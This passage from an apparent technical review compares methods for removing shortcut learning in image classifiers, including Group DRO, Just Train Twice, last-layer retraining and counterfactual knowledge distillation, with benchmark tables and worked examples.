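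Bareeva and colleagues tested the first two conditions on computer-generated birds and on skin images with plasters, ink marks and reflections. They report that R-ClArC did less harm than uniform correction while keeping reliance on the shortcuts low. However, the condition can only limit how often the projection does damage. When a detector finds a plaster, the projection still shrinks any valid feature that overlaps with the plaster's direction. When the detector misses a plaster, the network can still use it.

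## Can reweighting or changing the training images remove a shortcut?

In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so images that contradict the shortcut have almost no influence on the average loss. The methods in this section rebalance the training data by giving such images more weight or creating more of them, without acting directly on the network's explanations.

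### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If L(g) is the average loss in group g, Sagawa and colleagues minimise the largest L(g). Training only on the current worst group at each step is unstable, so their algorithm gives every group a weight q(g) and adjusts the weights gradually:

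new q(g) = q(g) × exp(η × L(g)) / S

Here η is a step size, and S is the sum of the numerators for all the groups, so the new weights add up to 1. The algorithm then adjusts the network to lower the weighted sum of the group losses.

The next table shows one update with invented losses and equal starting weights. The step size is 1, large enough to make the change easy to see.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | New weight |
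|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.46 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.6 | 0.25 | 4.95 | 0.49 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.49 | 0.15 |

Waterbirds on land now have about half the total weight, so each of the 56 images counts about 42 times as much as in ordinary training. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the group's weight to 0.72. Once the network improves on this group and does worse on another, weight shifts to the other group.

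However, a large network can memorise the 56 images. Their loss then falls to nearly zero, as it does in the other groups, and the group weights stop changing because they are multiplied by exp(0), which is 1. A network that fits every training image perfectly minimises both the worst-group loss and the average loss, whatever cues it uses. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on the celebrity portraits. Group DRO helped on Waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy was still 23 points lower on test images than on training images.

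Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder, either by multiplying the usual penalty on large weights by 10,000 or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Settings | Ordinary training, test images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
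| Early stopping | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training much worse. When a network cannot fit every image, misclassifying the rare ones raises the average loss least.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. With C set to 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C to 4 favoured the small groups too much and harmed performance on the large ones.

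After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group. The simpler method of sampling all groups equally often throughout training reached 88.0%, so most of the gain on Waterbirds comes from balancing the groups rather than adapting the weights. Group DRO adds less than 5% to the training time, but it needs a group label for every training image.

### Learning from a first network's mistakes

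Someone who wants to use Group DRO on Waterbirds has to label the background of all 4,795 training images. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using the errors of a first network to find the rare groups:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on the same data, repeating each listed image a fixed number of times.

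The method relies on networks' tendency to learn the shortcut first. Stopping early matters because a fully trained network would classify every training image correctly and leave the list empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well.

The second network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, up from 72.6% with ordinary training, but its average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. The list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these were only 19% of its images. The rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that the list had about 260 images and that more than half showed waterbirds on water. The background in those images matches the bird's usual habitat, so they were probably listed because waterbirds are the rarer class.

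Without these images, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, but replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and it matters little which images the first network got wrong.

Just Train Twice still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the number of passes and repetitions by measuring worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set of 1,199 images. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than their ordinary network's. With group labels for a random tenth of the validation set, it reached 86.9%, but with a twentieth it reached only 76.0%. So someone must already know what the shortcut is, though labelling about 120 images may be enough.

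### Are the valid features already in the network?

Both methods train a whole network again. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary because a network that relies on a shortcut has usually learned the valid features too, but its last layer gives them too little weight.

To test this, they made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on birds against natural backgrounds and against plain grey.

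| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, natural backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had never trained on a bird with the wrong background, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds (95.5%). It could tell the birds apart, but misleading backgrounds caused it to misclassify them.

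All of these networks had first trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of bird classes, so they may have learned the relevant features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on images made of two pictures, one above the other. The top picture was a 0 or a 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom picture was something harder to recognise. When the top digit always predicted the label, the networks used only that digit, and worst-group accuracy was 0%. This agrees with the extreme simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues had found.

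But a simple classifier trained on the frozen features could identify the bottom picture accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. If it was a car or a truck, this worked well only when the top digit was misleading in at least 1% of the training images. So when a shortcut never fails and is much simpler than the valid cue, the network may not learn the valid cue well enough for the classifier to recover it.

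### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the finding into a method called deep feature reweighting, or DFR. DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces the last layer with a new one and trains only that layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. This set contains all the validation images from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. A penalty on the weights sets many of them to zero, which removes the corresponding features from the decision. DFR repeats this last-layer training on ten such sets and averages the weights.

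The next table compares the original results on Waterbirds. Each paper trained its own ordinary network, so the starting points differ.

| Method | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, with the method | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 63.7% | 91.4% | All training and validation images |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 86.7% | Validation images, to choose settings |
| DFR | 74.9% | 92.9% | Validation images, to choose settings and retrain |

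DFR matched Group DRO with far fewer labels and much less computation. Retraining the last layer took minutes on a single graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images.

The same technique also reduces texture bias. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on photographs that Geirhos and colleagues had repainted. Shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0% without any change to the filters, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the repainted photographs raises shape bias to 81.4%, so the last layer accounts for only part of the preference for texture.

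### What retraining the last layer leaves in place

The balance of the new data seems to matter more than the retraining. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported gains even when the new data were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of rare to common images in both sets, from 1 in 20 to equal numbers, with the amount of data held constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the new data were better balanced than the training data. They attribute the earlier gain on Waterbirds to the use of validation images, which are better balanced than the training images.

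Balance is hard to achieve when the rare groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender point out that the smallest group limits how many images a balanced set can take from each of the others. If the smallest of four groups has 10 images, the balanced set has 40, and the last layer of a ResNet-50 must learn weights for 2,048 features from those 40 images. A second shortcut would split the data into eight groups, some even smaller.

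Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to the skin images in which only harmless lesions have coloured patches next to them. They pasted patches onto pictures of cancers to create the missing group.

| Group | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
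| Harmless, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR helped the network detect many more cancers, but false alarms on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 5.7% to 22.3%. The shortcut probably did not cause the missed cancers, because the ordinary network detected about 65% of cancers with or without a patch. A more likely cause is that the training set had over seven times as many harmless lesions as cancers.

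After DFR, the patch affected accuracy more than before. Both cancers and harmless lesions were easier to classify with a patch than without one. One possible reason is that all the patches next to cancers were pasted in, including those in the retraining set, while the patches next to harmless lesions were real. The new last layer could have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. Le and colleagues did not test this.

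Le and colleagues examined individual units in the second-to-last layer. Some responded only to lesions and others mainly to patches, and DFR could keep the lesion units and switch off the patch units. But some of the units it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can only raise or lower the weight of such a unit as a whole. They based these findings on activation maps for a few images and acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

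### Replacing the background

Reweighting needs at least a few images that contradict the shortcut. If the training set has none, one can make them by cutting out the objects and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on such images relied much less on the background but did worse on the original photographs.

Kirichenko and colleagues largely avoided this loss by retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network, on equal numbers of original and altered photographs. Accuracy improved on objects whose background was random, black or a painting, and fell only slightly on the originals. It improved little on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects, where the background is not the main difference from the photographs.

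Background replacement requires an outline of every object. It also works only if the shortcut lies outside the object, so it cannot remove shortcuts such as the object's size or the colour of a tissue stain.

### Turning counterfactual images into training data

A network that classified ovarian follicles, the structures in which egg cells mature, used size as a shortcut. Toxicologists count primordial and growing follicles in rats to test whether a chemical harms reproduction. A primordial follicle has a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, and a growing follicle has more. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) found that attribution maps for a follicle detector did not show the expected focus on cell layers. The maps also did not show what the detector used instead.

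Counterfactual images, which are altered just enough to change the network's answer, gave a clearer result. The generator turned "primordial" into "growing" by enlarging the follicle without adding any cells. In a later set of 1,507 images, a rule based on size alone would be right for 82%.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, uses these images to correct the network. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the current version:

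1. For each training image, a generator alters the image until the network changes its answer.
2. A judge, either a person or a trusted model, compares the two images and decides whether the true label has changed.
3. If the label has not changed, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. If the label has changed, the method discards the image.
4. The network trains on the enlarged set, and the process can start again.

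An enlarged primordial follicle is still primordial, so it joins the set as a large primordial follicle. The original data had only 155 of these and 776 small ones. Each addition makes size a worse predictor of the label. Delzer and Bender say that images whose true label has changed are less useful, because they usually fall into groups that already have many images. A network that relies on size rarely changes its answer unless the size changes, so a small primordial follicle that becomes a growing one will usually also become large. The 2023 version kept these images and gave them their new label.

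The generator has to make changes that a person can see, but the easiest way to change a network's answer is often to add noise too faint to notice. Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), the generator in the 2025 study, avoids this by using a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into realistic images. SCE also follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the network and is designed to change one feature at a time. When it makes several versions of an image, it blocks changes it has already used, so that the versions can reveal different shortcuts.

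Relying on the shortcut usually raises ordinary validation accuracy too, so CFKD uses *feedback accuracy* to determine when to stop. This is the share of counterfactual images, made from validation images, in which the judge agrees that the label has changed. It should rise as the network comes to rely on the valid feature.

### Results from 2025

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five tasks. For the first four in the table, they used 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between the shortcut and the label, where 1 would mean the shortcut always reveals the label. The last two columns show average group accuracy.

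| Task | Shortcut | Before | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Sex | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of follicle | Size | 65.9% | 83.9% |

CFKD scored highest on every task except the tissue samples, where RR-ClArC, which penalizes sensitivity to a concept direction, did better. Adding generated images does not by itself explain the gains. A control experiment used the same diffusion model to vary the training images at random, without looking for the network's weaknesses. This left accuracy unchanged on three tasks and improved it by 4 and 12 points on the other two.

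CFKD also worked when the shortcut predicted the label in every training image. Group DRO and DFR cannot handle that case, because two of the groups contain no images to reweight.

In most of these experiments, the judge was a model trained on additional data in which the shortcut did not predict the label. Anyone with such data could train on them directly, as Bender and colleagues noted in 2023, so the results show what CFKD can achieve with a nearly ideal judge. CFKD improved accuracy even when the shortcut and the label were unrelated. The 2025 study attributes this to the removal of other, unknown shortcuts, but the judge may also have passed on other knowledge from its additional data.

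Human judgement did improve the network in a smaller test on the squares, with a correlation of 0.6. An automatic check of which pixels had changed also improved it, and the trusted model improved it most. A person may have to compare a thousand or more pairs of images in each round, so the 2023 version offered a map that grouped similar changes and let the person reject a whole group at once.

### When the generator or the judge fails

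CFKD depends on a generator that can change the shortcut without changing the valid feature. If the generator always changed both, it would turn a small primordial follicle into a large growing one. The judge would correctly mark the label as changed, the method would discard the image, and the network would learn nothing. Feedback accuracy would then be high even though the network still relied on size.

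Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three older generators and again measured average group accuracy.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Tissue samples | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

Only SCE improved the network on all three tasks. On the tissue samples, ACE made no difference and the other two made the network worse. Bender and colleagues say that older generators may fail to find a change, produce too little variety, or favour features that cover few pixels. The last problem could explain why ACE did well when the shortcut was a small tag and failed when it was the whole background.

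If the judge wrongly marks an image's label as changed, the method discards a useful image, which slows the correction. If the judge wrongly marks the label as unchanged, the image joins the training set with a false label. When Bender and colleagues had a judge answer at random in the test on the squares, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

That extreme case does not show how much harm a judge who is wrong 5% of the time would do. In 2023, Bender and colleagues argued that CFKD should tolerate such errors about as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels. This is plausible for random errors but not systematic ones. A judge who also believed that large follicles are growing ones would accept every enlarged follicle as a real change, and the shortcut would remain.

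## Which corrections hold up when compared, and what do they make worse?

Most of these corrections come with tests by their own inventors, who chose different data and different starting networks. Delzer and Bender instead applied five of them to the same networks:

- DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO gives the most weight to the group that is doing worst.
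- P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from a layer.
- RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction.
- CFKD adds counterfactual images to the training set.

### Five methods and eight exceptions

The tasks were the five on which Bender and others had tested CFKD in 2025. Four of them had 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images of each class, leaving two rare groups with 8 training and 2 validation images each. In the asymmetric version, one class had this imbalance and the other was evenly split, leaving one rare group. The fifth task, which used follicle images, had a milder natural imbalance and brought the number of settings to nine.

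A ResNet-18 learned each task from random starting weights. In seven settings it classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but its worst-group accuracy on test images was as low as 1.0%. The table gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The methods that need group labels had the true ones. The last row is the mean of the nine settings.

| Task | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
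|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
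| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
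| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy in six of the nine settings. It had the best worst-group accuracy in only four, and RR-ClArC had the best in three. A correction can also improve one measure while worsening the other. On the symmetric smiling task, where the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark, Group DRO raised average group accuracy by 5.0 points but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%.

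On the asymmetric version of the Camelyon17 tissue samples, CFKD gained nothing on average and lowered worst-group accuracy by almost six points. DFR, the weakest method overall, had the best average here. Delzer and Bender found nothing obviously wrong with CFKD's counterfactual images. They point out that nobody knows what the ideal counterfactual for a tissue sample looks like, so such a failure is hard to diagnose without a pathologist.

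The squares task depends on only two brightness values, so Delzer and Bender could map a network's answer for every combination. In the symmetric version, the uncorrected network's answers depended almost not at all on the square. Group DRO corrected the answers for about half of the rare combinations but made the network less accurate on common ones. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved accuracy on the rare combinations without that loss of accuracy on common ones.

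The corrections also differ in how much computation they need. P-ClArC needed a minute or two of further training, while Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data. CFKD used the most computation because it generated four counterfactuals for every image.

### How fair the comparison was

Bender co-invented CFKD, and Delzer co-authored the 2025 study that tested it. In the symmetric settings and on the follicles, the results for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC match those of Bender and colleagues to the decimal, so they evidently come from the same runs. Only the four asymmetric settings provide new evidence about CFKD. CFKD came first in two, came second in one, and gained nothing in the fourth.

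The DFR results mostly differ between the two studies. On the symmetric tissue task, DFR reached 71.9% in 2025 and 63.2% in 2026. On the follicles, it reached 73.3% in 2025 and 82.7% in 2026. These differences of about nine points are as large as many of the differences between methods in the table.

The design also put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on held-out images, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data, so DFR had to reuse 32 training images. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, DFR had 93 images per group and the network started with 81.6% accuracy on them. There, DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD. Group DRO was similarly handicapped because it started from a network that had already fitted the exceptions.

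CFKD, by contrast, again benefited from additional data, because a model trained on balanced images replaced the human judge. The comparison would be fairer if DFR were given those images.

The other weak point was how the settings for each method were chosen. All the methods except CFKD relied on average group accuracy in the validation set, where each rare group has two images. One image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average of the four groups by 12.5. In a symmetric task, a network that is right on half of all rare images has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four rare validation images correctly. In 20 independent attempts, there is a 72% chance that this happens at least once.

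This matters most for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings to search. On the follicles, the version of P-ClArC chosen using the validation images scored 76.6% on the test. The same version would have scored 81.1% if the shortcut's direction had been estimated by covariance. CFKD used feedback accuracy instead, so the judge helped to choose the final network as well as to correct it.

### What happens without the true labels

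Delzer and Bender also tested whether SpRAy, which sorts attribution maps into groups, could supply the labels. It worked almost perfectly on the squares, where the shortcut is the brightness of the whole background. It gave no usable set of labels in four settings: both versions of the blond task, the asymmetric smiling task and the symmetric tissue task. (Their text names the symmetric smiling task instead, but their tables contain labels and results for it and none for the asymmetric version.)

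Even some of the labels that Delzer and Bender kept were poor. In the symmetric smiling task, SpRAy marked 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only 20% of them had one. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on plots of the maps. They knew which shortcut to look for, an advantage someone checking a new network would not have.

SpRAy also grouped tissue samples by a black bar across part of the image, and portraits by background colour. The bar appeared only in samples without cancer. These patterns may be real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but there were no labels to check them against.

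With SpRAy's labels, P-ClArC still improved average group accuracy in all five settings where Delzer and Bender could test it. RR-ClArC was less reliable, scoring 68.8% on the follicles, below the uncorrected network. Its scores also varied for reasons other than bad labels. On the symmetric squares, where SpRAy's labels were nearly identical to the true ones, its score rose from 79.6% to 86.8%.

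### Results on larger datasets

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 image and text datasets, training over 10,000 models. The table gives worst-group accuracy on six of the datasets when nobody had labelled the shortcut in the training or validation images. Without those labels, methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead. JTT stands for Just Train Twice, a method that repeats the images that a first network misclassifies.

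| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | JTT | DFR | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 73.1% | 71.2% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 57.6% | 68.3% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | 82.1% | 83.1% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet-9 backgrounds | 76.8% | 76.4% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 78.2% |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 68.6% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
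| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 41.7% | 74.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Mean of all 12 | 59.9% | 64.5% | 60.1% | 66.2% | 66.2% |

DFR, which did worst in Delzer and Bender's comparison, had the best mean here. Ordinary training came close to the best method on three of these six datasets and far behind on the other three. Yang and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the probability of a label into three factors:

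P(label | image) = object factor × context factor × P(label)

The object factor measures how well the object fits the label. The context factor is the probability of the context (such as the background) given the object and the label, divided by its probability given the object alone. The last factor is how common the label is.

In Waterbirds, for example, 23.2% of the training images show waterbirds. Land appears behind 5.0% of waterbirds and 74.1% of all birds, so the context factor for land is 0.068. Multiplying this factor by the share of waterbirds gives a 1.6% probability that a bird on land is a waterbird, ignoring the bird's appearance. Making the two classes equally common, without changing the backgrounds within each class, raises this to 5.0%. Balancing all four groups of bird and background raises it to 50%. Balancing classes therefore removes only part of the problem in Waterbirds,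 but it can remove most of it in a dataset where the main problem is a rare label.

CheXpert has this label imbalance, so the large gains there are not clear evidence that a method removes shortcuts. In MIMIC-CXR, where the main imbalance is between patient groups, no method beat ordinary training by more than 0.1 points.

Yang and colleagues also balanced the training of the last layer separately from that of the features. Balancing the last layer improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by shortcuts and by 11.9 points on those dominated by rare labels. It made no difference when some contexts were rare, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when the test contexts were missing from the training set. Balancing the features helped only when some contexts were rare, by 1.1 points. These results support the view that ordinary training often learns the valid features but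 weights them badly, though only for some kinds of data.

They recommend choosing settings by accuracy in the worst class when there are no group labels. On six datasets, worst-group accuracy under this rule averaged 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when settings were chosen by overall accuracy. But the rule would fail on Delzer and Bender's symmetric tasks, because a network that used only the shortcut would score 98% in both classes of the validation set.

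Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower *precision*, the share of a network's positive answers that are correct. On the datasets where Yang and colleagues plotted both, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in their worst class. In medicine, that can mean more false alarms, like those DFR caused on harmless skin lesions.

### When there are two shortcuts

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when a correction addresses only one of two shortcuts. Each image in its dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car against a background, with a second object beside the car. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two matches are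 independent, so both occur in 90.25% of the images and neither occurs in 0.25%.

Li and colleagues provided several methods with labels for the background but not for the object. They report drops in accuracy from its level on the training mixture, which the table converts into accuracies. DI gives the network separate class scores for each kind of background, and subsampling discards images until the groups are equally large.

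| Training | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| DFR | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| DI | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Subsampling | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |

With labels for the background alone, every method helped when the background was misleading and did harm when only the object was misleading. The reverse happened with labels for the object alone. Li and colleagues conclude that reducing one shortcut amplifies the other.

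Some of this harm can arise even if the network relies no more on the object than before. Suppose a network adds 3 points for the car, 2 for the background and 2 for the object, but subtracts the points of any cue that misleads. If only the object misleads, the total is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. If the background misleads too, the total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the answer is wrong. Removing the background's 2 points gives 3 − 2 = 1 in both cases. The network now classifies the worst group correctly, but its margin falls from 3 to 1 in the group where only the object misleads, because the background no longer offsets the object.

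The results for DI and subsampling fit this account. When the object was misleading, their accuracy hardly depended on the background. The average of the last two columns is 58% for ordinary training, 69% for DI and 57% for subsampling, so the loss in one column mostly matches the gain in the other. The average fell to 54% for Group DRO, which suggests that this method may also have made the network rely more on the object.

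*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified linear model trained on edited images, such as photographs with a new background. As the edits cover more of the shortcuts, worst-group accuracy never falls, but accuracy in individual groups can fall. Deep networks showed the same pattern on synthetic and real images.

Alavi also examines what happens when the check on the edits makes mistakes, as CFKD's judge might. The model tolerates wrongly accepted edits up to a certain rate, which is higher when the edits cover more shortcuts. But if the training data are otherwise free of noise, a single wrongly accepted edit can make one version of the model ignore the valid feature altogether.

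Methods that infer the groups from a network's mistakes have another difficulty when the data contain two shortcuts. On UrbanCars, a network trained in the ordinary way learned the background first. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice therefore corrected mainly for the background if the first network stopped after one pass, and mainly for the object if it stopped after two. In both cases, accuracy for the other cue was worse than with ordinary training.

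### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training photographs of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have this watermark, and ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly.

When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points, from almost zero. This increase is large, but it also suggests that something else, such as the watermark obscuring the object, caused much of the overall loss.

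They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with three kinds of altered images, each meant to reduce reliance on one cue. Repainted images reduced the loss of accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but they increased reliance on the watermark, which now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. New backgrounds reduced reliance on backgrounds but had the same side effect.

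This is much weaker evidence of a trade-off than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 6 points on cartons is three photographs. Neither kind of training greatly changed the overall loss of accuracy from the watermark.

To avoid trade-offs, Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble. It trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, plus a small classifier that estimates which kind of change a new image contains, and combines the layers' outputs according to that estimate. On UrbanCars, accuracy when both cues were misleading was 5.9 points below accuracy on the training mixture, compared with 69.2 points below for ordinary training. On ImageNet, the method reduced reliance on the watermark, texture and background at the same time.

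The method doesn't need labels for individual images, but someone has to know every shortcut and how to alter it. The tests also favour the method, because it trains on the same kinds of change they contain, including the watermark.

### Resistance to attacks and reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can also reduce one weakness while making another worse. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. Ten were trained against attacks that limit the total change to an image (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and ten against attacks that limit the change to any single pixel.

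On ImageNet-9, the gap in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained against the first kind of attack and five of the ten trained against the second. A ResNet-50 trained against the strongest attack of the first kind lost 18.9% of its accuracy when same-class backgrounds were replaced with random ones, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the gap between matching and misleading backgrounds was larger for all ten networks trained against the first kind of attack and six of those trained against the second.

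They explain this with a linear model. If its errors have a standard deviation of σ without an attack and the attacker has a budget of ε, the average loss under attack is

(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) × σ + ε‖w‖)²

Here ‖w‖ is the size of the model's weights. If the attack is limited in the total change it can make, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If it is limited in how much it can change each input, ‖w‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

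Suppose the bird and the background carry the same information and their weights must add up to 1. With all the weight on the bird, ‖w‖ is 1 by either measure. With 0.5 on each, it falls to 0.71 by the first measure but stays at 1 by the second. Spreading the weight across both therefore protects the model against the first kind of attack, because the attacker has to split a limited perturbation between them.

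It protects against the second kind of attack only if the background varies on a larger scale than the bird. If the background's values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 has the same effect, and ‖w‖ falls to 0.33. This could explain why the effect on real networks was weaker for this kind of attack.

Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate in general, which could exaggerate their apparent weaknesses. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy on unusual images by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for all networks on noisy or blurred ImageNet photographs, which keep their backgrounds. It was lower for the adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places.

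Singla and Feizi, like Neuhaus and colleagues, looked for ImageNet shortcuts in an adversarially trained network, which may rely on backgrounds more than an ordinary one does. Their claim that the shortcuts they found are common therefore depends on their tests on ordinary networks.

### Newer architectures and pretrained models

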